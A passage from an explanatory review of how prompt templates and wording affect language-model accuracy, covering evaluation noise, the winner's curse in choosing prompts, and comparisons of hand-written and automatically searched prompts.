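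Some of these losses look like misread answers. The distilled DeepSeek model's spread of 91.6 points means it scored at most 8.4 percent with its worst template, while a model that called every review positive would score about 50. The researchers cut the answers off after 32 tokens, and a model that writes out its reasoning first will often not have reached its answer by then. Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B fell to 43.4 and 48.8 percent with the instruction first, at or below the level of guessing, and part of that may also come from misread answers. Phi-4-mini fell from 92.1 to 86.0 percent and Qwen-2.5-7B from 89.7 to 83.2, and these smaller losses are more believable as effects of the wording.

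### The wording of the answer options

Comparing option probabilities can also produce a gap between models that should know the same things. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same 120 billion tokens of text, in the original and in translation. When they compared the probabilities of the options on ARC-Easy, the smallest English model was 5.3 points ahead of its Spanish counterpart. Dividing by each option's general probability, as Holtzman and colleagues do, still left a gap of 4.4 points. When the models had to write the answers themselves, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

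Replacing only the right answer with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy on ARC by about 8 points for the smallest English model and 14 for the larger ones. This test favors the right answer, since picking the best of several wordings for one option is bound to help that option. The proposed method, ParaEval, therefore gives every option up to six wordings and scores each option by its most probable one. This reduced the gaps between models with the same knowledge to less than 1 point. Open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters showed a similar sensitivity to wording, so it doesn't disappear with size.

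### Newer models

Studies from 2026 report template effects ranging from none to a gap of 75 points, mostly because they count different things.

One of the largest effects comes from *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026), which reworded the questions themselves and left the template alone. One AI model wrote the rewordings and another checked that the right answer stayed the same, leaving about 20 versions per question. The study tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4 percent with the original wording. It answered only 38.2 percent of the problems correctly in every version, and 99.2 percent in at least one. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between the every-version and at-least-one-version scores averaged 74.7 percentage points.

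This gap differs from the spread that Sclar and colleagues measure, because no single wording scored 38.2 percent. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of getting each version right gets all 20 versions right only 0.95²⁰ = 36 percent of the time. We would therefore expect a figure this low from a good model that makes occasional errors on any wording.

Some of the rewordings may also change a problem's meaning. The models lost the most, 48.9 percent of their correct answers, when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions. In the printed example, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a list of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it doesn't have enough information. The example is shortened, but the part shown leaves out the thicknesses, and if the full version does too, the reply is correct. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked the rewordings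 or the scoring. The finding that the models lost 11.7 percent of their correct answers when white space was added is more solid, because white space can't change the meaning. The most harmful kinds of rewording were also largely the same across the eight models, whereas in the earlier studies formats that suited one model often failed on another.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, the choice of prompt hardly changed the strongest models' scores. One prompt only asked the question, one gave the model the role of an expert instructor with a prescribed method, and one required a single-letter answer. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8. These scores are so close to 100 percent that there was little room for a difference, and the same models might vary more on questions they find hard.

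Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, show the same pattern on a large scale. They wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, had the model Qwen-plus respond to all of them and had an AI judge score the responses from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score varied less between variants, a strong relationship (R² = 0.70) that they call a scaling law. Part of it must come from the maximum score of 100, because an instruction that averages 95 can't have many variants far above or below. Some variants also added typing errors, unrelated background or deliberate vagueness, so they were not all equivalent. Still, the paper has a useful practical result. Rewriting prompts with specific technical terms and explicit directions, such as "validate function parameters" instead of "check the inputs", cut the variance on coding tasks by 40.7 percent.

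Medical records are a harder test because the right answer depends on judgment. Kolbeinsson and colleagues asked models whether a clinician's request was answerable from a patient's chart, whether another model's answer was correct, and which type of multiple sclerosis a note recorded. They compared the answers with those from three paraphrases of the prompt. With prompts tuned for accuracy, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 7 to 9 percent of its answers, Llama-4 Maverick 22 to 31 percent, and GPT-OSS-20B 17 to 45 percent. Each figure is based on 50 records per task and three runs, so the exact values are uncertain. In a separate test on Llama 3 70B, prompts with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how often paraphrasing changed the answers.

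When the team tuned prompts for stability as well as accuracy, the flip rate fell in eight of nine cases. The largest fall was for Llama-4 Maverick on the first task, from 30.9 to 3.6 percent, but accuracy also dropped from 63.3 to 52.7 percent. On a task with two possible answers, like this one, a prompt that makes a model answer "Yes" every time has a flip rate of zero, so stability is only useful together with accuracy.

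The evidence on the most capable models is less detailed. Janeiro and colleagues cite Brittlebench, a 2026 benchmark in which prompt changes that preserved meaning lowered leading models' accuracy by up to 12 percent and changed their ranking in most comparisons.

### Users who write differently

Ordinary users don't compare ten templates and pick one, so if a model does better with well-organised prompts, people who write that way get better answers to the same question. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* using MedQA, a set of medical exam-style questions. GPT-5.5 rewrote each question in three styles, those of a person with little health knowledge, an ordinary adult and an educated person without medical training. The rewrites had to keep every clinical fact. A further version kept the question and added instructions to reason systematically,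 as an experienced user might. GPT-5.4-mini then answered all the versions.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original question | 82.6% |
| Person with little health knowledge | 82.4% |
| Ordinary adult | 82.7% |
| Educated person | 82.9% |
| Added reasoning instructions | 83.4% |

The differences are tiny. Only one of the ten comparisons, between the lowest and the highest score, was statistically significant, with a gap of 1.0 point and a confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.9. Ten independent comparisons with no real differences would produce at least one significant result about 40 percent of the time. The scores do rise in the order the researchers predicted, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the version with reasoning instructions gives the model extra help as well as changing the style.

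They also tried having a model rewrite each request into a clear, structured form before GPT-5.4-mini answered it. Accuracy rose to between 83.4 and 83.9 percent for all four styles, and the gap between the lowest and highest styles halved. This suggests that a company running such a service could remove most of the small disadvantage without asking users to learn anything.

The result doesn't show how real people would fare. A model wrote the styles and was told to leave nothing out, whereas a worried patient may forget to mention a drug or describe the wrong symptom as the main one. Jin and colleagues say that their figures compare artificial styles and don't measure the experience of real groups. The study is good evidence that plain vocabulary alone lowers a current model's accuracy very little on exam-style questions. Missing information could lower accuracy much more, and rewriting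 the question can't restore what was left out.

### Where the template still matters

The scoring rule has the largest effect on the measured spread between templates. Spreads of tens of points occur mainly when the rule compares the probabilities of a few answers or accepts an answer in only one form. Sclar and colleagues found that 24 percent of their small format edits changed accuracy by at least 5 points under strict matching, but only 11 percent did when scoring compared probabilities. Structured outputs prevent the scorer from misreading answers, so any spread that remains in a film-review system that uses them comes from the model.

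Small open models remain the most sensitive to the template. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found lower sensitivity in larger models, fine-tuned models and prompts with demonstrations. They measured changes in how combinations of words contribute to the model's score for the right answer, so their results don't translate directly into points of accuracy. A given model may also not follow the tendency, as the film-review spreads of Mistral-7B and Phi-4-mini show. For strong reasoning models, the template's measured effect on average accuracy is a point or less, but on tests where they already get nearly every question right.

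The template matters most on tasks where the model is undecided, such as hard science questions, clinical judgments and questions without a right answer. Thakur and colleagues found that rewording the prompt turned 38.1 percent of the model's low-confidence correct answers wrong, compared with 18.5 percent of its high-confidence ones. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), the type of prompt affected the answers of Gemma and Llama models on every dataset, and the statistical signal was several times stronger for questions about values and beliefs than for knowledge tests. Film reviews are mostly easy, so a strong model should change few of its answers when the template changes.

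## Choosing between candidate templates on limited data

Many people choose between templates for the same task by trying each on an input or two. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people without AI expertise write prompts for a chatbot. The participants tried wordings ad hoc, although the tool they used supported systematic testing. They also trusted a wording that had worked once or gave up on one that had failed once.

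A single output is weak evidence of which template is better. Suppose one template classifies 80 percent of film reviews correctly, another classifies 60 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. If a user tries both on one review, they will both be right or both be wrong 56 percent of the time. Only the better template will be right 32 percent of the time, and only the worse one 12 percent. Testing on more reviews makes the comparison more reliable, but comparing many templates introduces another error.

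### Why the best score is too high

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in a test as a random sample of all the items it could have contained. For an accuracy p measured on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80 percent accuracy, that is 2.5 points on 250 reviews and 4 points on 100, so the same template could easily have scored 76 or 84 on another 100 reviews.

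Suppose a user has ten templates that are all truly 80 percent accurate, and scores each on its own sample of 100 reviews. Some templates will get easier samples than others, and the user will pick the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the largest of ten independent normal random numbers lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. The winner will therefore appear about 1.54 × 4 = 6.2 points better than it is, with a score of about 86 percent. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The table gives its approximate average size, in percentage points, for equally good templates with 80 percent accuracy.

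| Reviews per template | Best of 4 | Best of 10 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 7.1 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Real templates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for separating the two parts. Let s be the standard deviation of the templates' true accuracies and e the standard error of each score. The winner's expected lead over the average template is 1.54 × √(s² + e²) for ten templates, and the share of it that is real is

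s² / (s² + e²)

If s and e are both 4 points, the winner scores about 8.7 points above the average, and half of that lead is luck. If s is only 1 point and e is still 4, only 1/17 of the lead is real. Someone comparing small rewordings of a template that already works is probably in the second situation.

### Scoring every template on the same items

The user can reduce the error without collecting more reviews by running all the templates on the same 100. An unusually easy set of reviews then raises every template's score, which doesn't affect the choice. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, and it works the same way for two templates on one model.

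When two templates are scored on the same reviews, only the reviews that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If d is the share of such reviews, n is the number of reviews, and the templates are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(d/n). With 10 percent disagreement on 100 reviews, it is 3.2 points, compared with 5.7 points on separate samples. The best of ten equally good templates then looks too good by about 1.54 × √(d/2n), or 3.4 points, compared with 6.2 on separate samples. If a strong model changes only 1 percent of its answers between templates, the best one looks about 1.1 points too good.

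*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes similar noise in evaluations of whole models. HumanEval has only 164 programming problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Controlled comparisons of models on the same problems can detect differences several times smaller than separate scores can.

The paired method also gives a quick check that needs no software. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, count the answers that a new prompt fixes and the ones it breaks. In one run, where the task was to decide whether a courtroom statement is hearsay, a rewritten prompt fixed seven answers and broke six. With thirteen answers changed, a net gain of one is no evidence of improvement. On a test of following formatting instructions, another prompt fixed twelve and broke two. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin split at least that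 unevenly only about 1.3 percent of the time, so this gain is probably real.

### Editing and retesting on the same small set

People who write prompts often change a sentence, rerun the same fifty examples and keep the change if the score goes up. Hu and Tang automated this loop. In each round, a Qwen model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version. Every round used the same small selection set, and the researchers measured the real accuracy on 600 other items.

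With 16 selection items, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on held-out ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Most rewrites after the first made the prompt worse, and only 4 to 39 percent, depending on the setting, improved it. A person might do better than these small models, but accepting every edit that raises the score is still risky.

When most edits do harm, an edit should have to win by some margin. If scoring errors are independent, the best margin for a single decision is

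−μ × e² / s²

where μ is the average true effect of an edit, s the standard deviation of the true effects and e the standard error of the measured gain. Suppose edits cost 2 points on average, vary by 2 points, and the user measures gains with an error of 3 points. The margin is then 2 × 9 / 4 = 4.5 points.

The evidence for using such margins is weak. Hu and Tang tested several stricter rules, including one that used estimates from earlier runs, and none produced better final prompts than keeping whichever prompt scored higher. Larger selection sets led to better prompts for classifying questions by type but not for school mathematics. Keeping the highest scorer therefore seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats its winning score as an estimate of its accuracy.

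### Choosing with five examples

Templates were attractive because they seemed to need few labelled examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that earlier work had overstated this advantage, because researchers had used large held-out sets to choose the prompts they then tested with a few examples. Brown and colleagues, for example, tried different phrasings to improve GPT-3's validation accuracy. Perez and colleagues also found that the developers of CLIP, an image classifier known for working without task-specific training, had tuned its prompts and class names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers credited prompt tuning alone with a gain of 5 percent.

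To measure the effect, the researchers used only five labelled examples per task and chose prompts in two ways. The first had the model predict each example from the other four, as in leave-one-out calibration. The second had it predict each example from the ones before it. Both methods compared prompts by the probability the model gave to the right answer, because accuracy on five examples can take only six values and would produce many ties. The researchers averaged over all 120 orders of the examples.

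The main test covered 41 types of fact, such as a person's birthplace, with an average of 12 prompts for each. Some prompts were hand-written, and others were automatic paraphrases or phrases taken from Wikipedia. The test used nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones on average and closed only 20 to 40 percent of the gap between an average prompt and the best.

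For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56 percent of the time, and for the largest GPT-3 about half the time. In roughly 27 percent of cases, the chosen prompt did about 13 percent worse than the average one. Neither using up to 40 examples nor adding computation consistently improved the results.

The gap of 5 to 7 points is probably somewhat too large. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the held-out examples, as earlier work had done, so its score is partly luck, like that of any prompt picked for scoring highest. This doesn't affect the finding that choosing with five examples was barely better than picking a prompt at random.

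The pattern was similar on three classification tasks with only three or four hand-written prompts to choose from, all taken from earlier papers. On CommitmentBank, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the largest GPT-3 had a 20 percent chance of losing 15 percent accuracy compared with the average prompt.

Settings other than the wording caused the same problem. ADAPET, a later competitor of PET, averaged 77.2 on eight language tasks when the researchers chose its training settings on validation data. With settings chosen from the 32 training examples, it averaged 73.0 or 73.4, depending on how they were chosen, both below the 74.1 that PET's developers had reported. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example used to choose a prompt as part of a method's training data.

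None of these older models was a modern chat model, but a better model doesn't make five examples more informative. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error on five examples is 18 percentage points. Someone with only a handful of labelled examples will probably do as well by choosing a clear template and using the examples as demonstrations instead of comparing templates on them.

### How much would chance give?

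A user with enough labelled data can calculate how large a gain to expect from luck alone. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, call this the chance baseline. It is how far the top scorer among N candidates would come out ahead of the starting prompt, on average, if no candidate were a real improvement. They compute it from answers that the user already has:

1. Score the starting prompt and all the candidates on the same test items.
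2. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from these items, allowing repeats, and calculate each candidate's gain over the starting prompt on it.
3. Subtract from each gain the gain that the candidate had on the real test set. This leaves only the random variation.
4. Record the largest of the remaining numbers.
5. Repeat this 4,000 times. The average of the recorded numbers is the chance baseline, and the share of them at least as large as the observed best gain is a p-value.

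The method uses the same resampled items for every prompt, so it takes account of how much the prompts' errors overlap.

Marchenko and Somov applied it to three benchmarks using Google's Gemma 3 12B, an open model. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and each comment is labeled with the identity group it mentions, such as women or Muslims. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, in ten genres of text. The third benchmark contains toxic and harmless comments in six languages. Developers who want a prompt to work for every group often judge it by its worst group, so Marchenko and Somov used the lowest balanced accuracy in any group. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

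| Benchmark | Prompts compared | Best gain | Chance baseline | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity in six languages | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than chance alone would give on average. The prompts changed the model's behaviour, mainly by making it more or less likely to call a comment toxic, but none significantly improved balanced accuracy on the full test set. On MultiNLI, the best gain was 2.7 times what chance alone would give on average.

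The result for six languages is harder to interpret. One prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by a statistically significant 6.1 points. But accuracy on German fell, making it the new worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. A worst-group score can therefore hide a real improvement as well as exaggerate a false one.

Most of these prompts were machine-made. On CivilComments, search programs produced 25 of the 36, and the other 11 were one-line edits to the starting prompt's rule for unclear cases, such as telling the model to prefer "toxic" when unsure. The same statistics apply to hand-written prompts, because the winner's curse depends on the number of candidates, the number of items and how often the candidates' answers differ.

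People usually compare fewer prompts than a program does, which makes the curse smaller, but they are less likely to keep count. Every wording tried on the test items counts toward N, even if it was later abandoned. Minor edits by hand also tend to produce less noise than a program's rewrites. Marchenko and Somov found that outputs from machine-made prompts disagreed with those from the starting prompt about twice as often as outputs from one-line edits did, so a baseline calculated from small edits alone would be too low for machine-made prompts.

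### A gain on one model may be a loss on another

A gain that passes this test may still not carry over to other models. On Gemma, four machine-made prompts significantly improved the initially worst group. Marchenko and Somov ran the same prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. With the starting prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma and were weak on mostly the same groups. The table gives the gain on the initially worst group in percentage points.

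| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toxicity prompt, Amharic | +6.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| Second toxicity prompt, Amharic | +5.5 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| First contradiction prompt, hardest genre | +3.2 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Second contradiction prompt, hardest genre | +3.8 | −2.4 | 0.0 |

None of the four gains held on either model. Three of the losses on MultiNLI were statistically significant, and the winner's curse can only explain gains that shrink towards zero on new data. The searches had probably fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes. Four prompts are a small sample, and all the models are well behind the best of late 2026, but the direction was consistent.

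Perez and colleagues found better transfer with simpler prompts. A prompt they chose for its accuracy on held-out data also worked reasonably well on models of similar size, though less well as the difference in size grew. Their candidates were ordinary ways of stating a fact that no program had adjusted to a model's errors. A plain instruction is probably closer to these candidates, while a template that someone has repeatedly patched after reading one model's mistakes is probably more like the machine-made prompts.

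### When the test items guide the writing

Writing a prompt after seeing the test items causes a larger error than choosing between finished prompts. Mitra and Mahmud tested this by having GPT-5 rewrite a prompt for the hearsay task based on the model's mistakes. When the feedback came from only 30 training items, the model's correct answers on the 64 test items rose from 44 to 47. When the feedback also included the test items, they rose to 61.

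The exact numbers aren't reliable because they come from a single run with an early version of their program, but a prompt can contain rules and examples that give the right answers to particular test items without helping on new ones. The same thing can happen when a person reads the misclassified test reviews and adds a sentence to the prompt for each. Reading the outputs that the scoring rule marked wrong is still good advice, but they should come from the development set, the labelled examples set aside for choosing between prompts.

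Even with the test items hidden, validation scores overstated the improvement. In the 17 runs where the program returned a changed prompt, accuracy rose on average by 7.9 points on the validation examples, which helped guide the rewriting, and by 5.2 points on the test. In the run that fixed seven answers and broke six, the number of correct answers rose from 19 to 24 out of 25 on validation and from 35 to 36 out of 49 on the test.

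### A procedure for 400 labelled reviews

Suppose a user has 400 labelled film reviews, a plain template and ten alternatives. The following steps guard against the errors above.

1. Put 200 reviews in a development set and 200 in a test set at random, before writing the alternatives. Reviews of the same film should go in the same set, because they are not independent. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make the standard error look three times too small.
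2. Keep a list of every template tried, including the abandoned ones, and decide in advance how to choose the winner. Marchenko and Somov found that a small penalty for long prompts could determine the result. On MultiNLI, it cut the average share of selections that led to a significant gain from 75 percent to zero.
3. Run every template on all the development reviews, and run the plain one twice. The second run shows how many answers change with no change in the wording. Mitra and Mahmud's model solved 4 of 30 mathematics problems in one run and 3 in the next with an identical prompt, although they had set it to minimise randomness.
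4. Compare each alternative with the plain template on the same reviews and calculate the chance baseline. With ten alternatives and 10 percent disagreement, it is about 2.4 points. If the best gain isn't clearly larger, there is no good reason to prefer the winner to the plain template, and the user can pick whichever is shorter or easier to maintain.
5. Run the plain template and the winner once on the test set, and report the difference with its standard error, which here would be about 2.2 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for comparisons of this kind, which works from a table of individual items. If the user edits the template after seeing the test results, the next edit needs a new test set.
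6. Repeat the comparison when the model changes, starting again from the plain template. Marchenko and Somov paid less than $2.50 per benchmark to check their prompts on a second model.

Two hundred test reviews are enough to detect a large difference between templates but not a small one. If two templates disagree on 10 percent of reviews, a user needs about 310 reviews for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, and nearly 900 for 3 points. Someone with fewer labels can still avoid the bias, but the estimate will be imprecise. Hu and Tang found that using 64 held-out items removed the average exaggeration from a reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

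## Hand-written prompts compared with automatically searched ones

A better prompt than the hand-written one almost certainly exists, but it helps a user only if a program can find it with the labelled examples available and it still performs better on new inputs.

An automatic prompt search is a program that proposes prompts, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best. Most searches start from a seed prompt, which a person usually writes. Searches differ mainly in how they propose new prompts. The early ones, built for models like BERT, used the model's internal numbers to do this, while most later ones ask a language model to write a better instruction.

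### Word search with gradients

Shin and colleagues published AutoPrompt in 2020. It places a row of filler tokens between the review and the answer slot and replaces them one at a time:

1. The program runs the prompt on some labelled reviews and computes a gradient, which estimates how the probability of the right label word would change if one filler token changed slightly.
2. It uses the gradient to list the vocabulary tokens that should raise this probability most.
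3. It tries each listed token in the prompt, because the gradient is only an estimate, and keeps the one that works best.
4. It moves to another position and repeats.

AutoPrompt also picks the label words from the labelled examples, and it does not change the model's weights. The finished prompt is usually a string of unrelated words. The user needs full access to the model, since a service that returns only text provides no gradients.

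### Templates from a second model

The method that Gao and colleagues developed, LM-BFF, produces templates that mostly read like ordinary language. It takes them from T5, a Google model trained to fill gaps of any length. Given "Thank you … me to your party … week", T5 supplies "for inviting" and "last". The search has four steps:

1. Take each labelled review and put its correct label word after it, with a gap on either side of the word, as in "No reason to watch it. [gap] terrible [gap]".
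2. Let T5 fill the gaps one token at a time. A template has to suit every review, so the program adds up the log-probabilities that T5 gives a token across all the training examples, and continues with the tokens that have the highest totals.
3. Keep a large set of the best templates, for instance 100.
4. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on the 32 training reviews with each template, and choose the template that scores best on 32 other labelled reviews.

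In symbols, step 2 looks for the template T with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on that maximises

Σⱼ Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ log P_T5(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁, x with the label word of y)

For film reviews, the three best templates were "A [MASK] one.", "A [MASK] piece." and "All in all [MASK]." For entailment on the SNLI dataset, the best one put "no" after the answer slot, so a filled-in prompt could read "Yes, no, an animal is moving."

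The table compares these templates with the hand-written ones from the same paper. Each score is an average over five draws of examples, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Hand-written | Found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.7 (0.9) | 92.3 (1.0) |
| Film reviews (MR) | 87.0 (1.2) | 85.5 (2.8) |
| Product reviews (CR) | 90.3 (1.0) | 89.0 (1.4) |
| Question type (TREC) | 84.8 (5.1) | 88.2 (2.0) |
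| Entailment (SNLI) | 77.2 (3.7) | 77.1 (2.1) |
| Entailment (RTE) | 69.1 (3.6) | 73.9 (2.2) |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 64.5 (4.2) | 68.3 (7.4) |

Over all 16 test sets in the paper, the search scored higher on nine, the hand-written template scored higher on five, and two were tied. The search averaged about 1.4 points higher. If the draws are treated as independent, the gap on RTE is about 2.5 times its standard error, and the gap on question type is only about 1.4 times. Gao and colleagues noticed that the search helped most where a good template is hard to think of. "It was great" is an obvious way to end a film review, and the search didn't improve on it.

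They also kept the hand-written template and searched for label words instead. For each class, the program lists the words the model predicts as most likely in the slot, then tries combinations of them and fine-tunes the best few. On film reviews it found "irresistible" and "pathetic", and its third choice was "delicious" and "bad". On SNLI, one of its best sets used "Hi" to mean that the second sentence follows from the first. The searched words scored 1.2 points lower than the hand-picked ones on film reviews and 1.6 points lower on SNLI, but 2.2 points higher on question type.

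A search can easily supply many templates. On the entailment task MNLI, an ensemble of 20 models, each trained with a different searched template, scored 72.7 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for PET's four hand-written templates. With only four searched templates, the score was 70.4 percent.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their search needs either hand-picked label words to find templates or a hand-written template to find label words, and they write that this biases it towards prompts they might already have imagined. Their comparison is therefore between a hand-written prompt and prompts found by a search that started from part of that prompt.

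### Learned vectors in place of words

A language model first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. A learned prompt, also called a soft prompt, uses vectors directly in place of the template's words. The developer adjusts these vectors by gradient descent on labelled examples, as training adjusts a model's weights. The vectors don't have to match any word, so the search covers everything a written template could express and much more. P-tuning, which Liu, Zheng and colleagues proposed as the alternative to wordings like "located in which country?", works this way.

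Methods that learn a prompt as vectors differ in what they train. Some keep the model fixed and train only the prompt vectors, and some add learned vectors at every layer. DART starts from a hand-written prompt and also trains the vectors of the label words. Nobody can read a learned prompt or check it for mistakes, and it works only on the model it was trained with, so users of a chat service generally can't use one.

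### Early tests against hand-written prompts

Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2022), in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and ALBERT with six kinds of prompt on eight language tasks. They trained on 16 examples per class, chose the training settings by cross-validation instead of using a large development set, and repeated each run with ten random starting points.

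The hand-written prompts from earlier papers did best on average for both models. Logan and colleagues also wrote one new prompt per task by intuition and never edited it after seeing scores. These new prompts did noticeably worse, and many of the alternatives beat them, including learned vectors. For film reviews, the earlier prompt was "It was [MASK]." with "great" and "terrible", and the new one was "Overall my impression is [MASK]." with "good" and "bad". Both are reasonable English, but earlier researchers had tuned the earlier prompts on validation data. "Hand-written" can therefore mean either a first guess or the result of a long manual search, and the criticism that hand-written prompts are sub-optimal applies much more to first guesses.

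Logan and colleagues also tested null prompts, which contain only the input and the answer slot. They call these competitive, and on RoBERTa null prompts won about as many tasks as hand-written ones. Results varied widely by task, though: without a template, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 83.8 percent on film reviews and from 68.8 to 54.6 on RTE, but rose from 57.4 to 65.8 on QNLI. Most null prompts for sentence pairs put the slot between the two sentences, where Webson and Pavlick's empty template also did well.

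With the model's weights unchanged, neither AutoPrompt nor learned vectors matched the hand-written prompts on average. Shin and colleagues had designed AutoPrompt for larger training sets, and 16 examples per class provide little data for computing a gradient. Logan and colleagues add that other researchers got good results from learned vectors on larger models.

In *Revisiting Automated Prompting*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared AutoPrompt, DART and hand-written prompts on six datasets, with between 8 and 1,000 training examples per class. All three methods could also fine-tune RoBERTa-large. For the hand-written prompts, they took four to six templates per dataset from public collections and earlier papers and kept the one that scored best with 16 examples per class. The table shows percentage accuracy on film reviews.

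| Reviews per class | Fine-tuning without a template | AutoPrompt | DART | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 51.7 | 88.0 | 77.6 |
| 16 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| 100 | 89.6 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 89.4 |
| 1,000 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 90.1 | 92.3 |

Across 24 combinations of dataset and training size, the hand-written prompt was best in 13 and second best in 8. DART was best in 8, fine-tuning without a template in 3, and AutoPrompt in none. On one version of MNLI with 100 examples per class, AutoPrompt scored 39.5 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the hand-written prompt. Zhou and colleagues attribute AutoPrompt's poor results to its label words, which it chose from so few examples that they didn't suit the rest of the data.

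The hand-written prompts benefited from a small search, because each was the best of four to six templates. DART, the only automatic method that did well, started from the hand-written prompt. On film reviews, it beat the hand-written prompt by 10 points with 8 reviews per class but did worse with 100 or more. Automatic prompts were therefore not generally better, at least with the methods of 2020 and 2021. The results also suggest that starting from a good hand-written prompt helped more than a long search from scratch.

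### Language models that write the instructions

Chat models made a simpler kind of search possible, because a model that can follow instructions can usually write them too. Four methods for this kind of search are the best known.

APE prompts a model with some inputs and their correct outputs, plus a statement that a friend produced the outputs by following an instruction, and has the model write what that instruction was. It collects many candidate instructions this way, runs each one as a prompt on the labelled examples, and keeps the one that scores highest.

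In each round, OPRO gives the model its earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a new prompt that would score higher. OPRO then scores the new prompts and adds them to the list for the next round. The list includes each prompt's score, such as 71 or 78, but not which reviews the prompt got wrong.

DSPy is a programming framework for systems that may call a model several times. The developer declares the input and output of each step, such as a review and its sentiment, and supplies a scoring function. One of DSPy's search programs, MIPROv2, runs the system on training examples and saves successful runs as possible demonstrations. It then has a model draft instructions, and uses the scores so far to decide which combination of instructions and demonstrations to try next.

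GEPA learns from written accounts of its failures:

1. Run the current prompt on a few training examples and save everything the model wrote, including its reasoning.
2. Have a model read these records, describe what went wrong and rewrite the prompt to fix it. For film reviews, it might notice that the prompt mishandles sarcasm and add a rule.
3. Score the new prompt on each example. Keep any prompt that is the best so far on some example, even if its average is lower, so that a prompt with a good rule for sarcasm survives.
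4. Combine the lessons of the surviving prompts and repeat.

*GEPA* (2025) reports that its method beat MIPROv2 by more than 10 percent, including by 12 percent on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also beat a reinforcement learning method that used 24,000 training runs. These comparisons are with other automatic methods, so they don't show how much worse a good hand-written prompt would have done.

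Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *GFLOWPO*. They tested nine search methods, including their own, on Gemma-7B, an instruction-tuned Google model with 7 billion parameters that also wrote the prompts for their method. The fixed prompts in the table are a hand-written instruction and a prompt made of demonstrations, and the scores are accuracy in percent.

| Task | Hand-written | Demonstrations | APE | GEPA | GFlowPO |
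|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.1 | 66.2 | 83.2 | 87.6 | 93.0 |
| Same meaning? (MRPC) | 51.0 | 68.5 | 55.3 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 64.0 | 79.8 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 82.0 |
| Does it answer the question? (QNLI) | 73.0 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 67.0 | 63.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 47.0 | 67.9 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
| Average | 65.2 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 75.2 | 78.7 |

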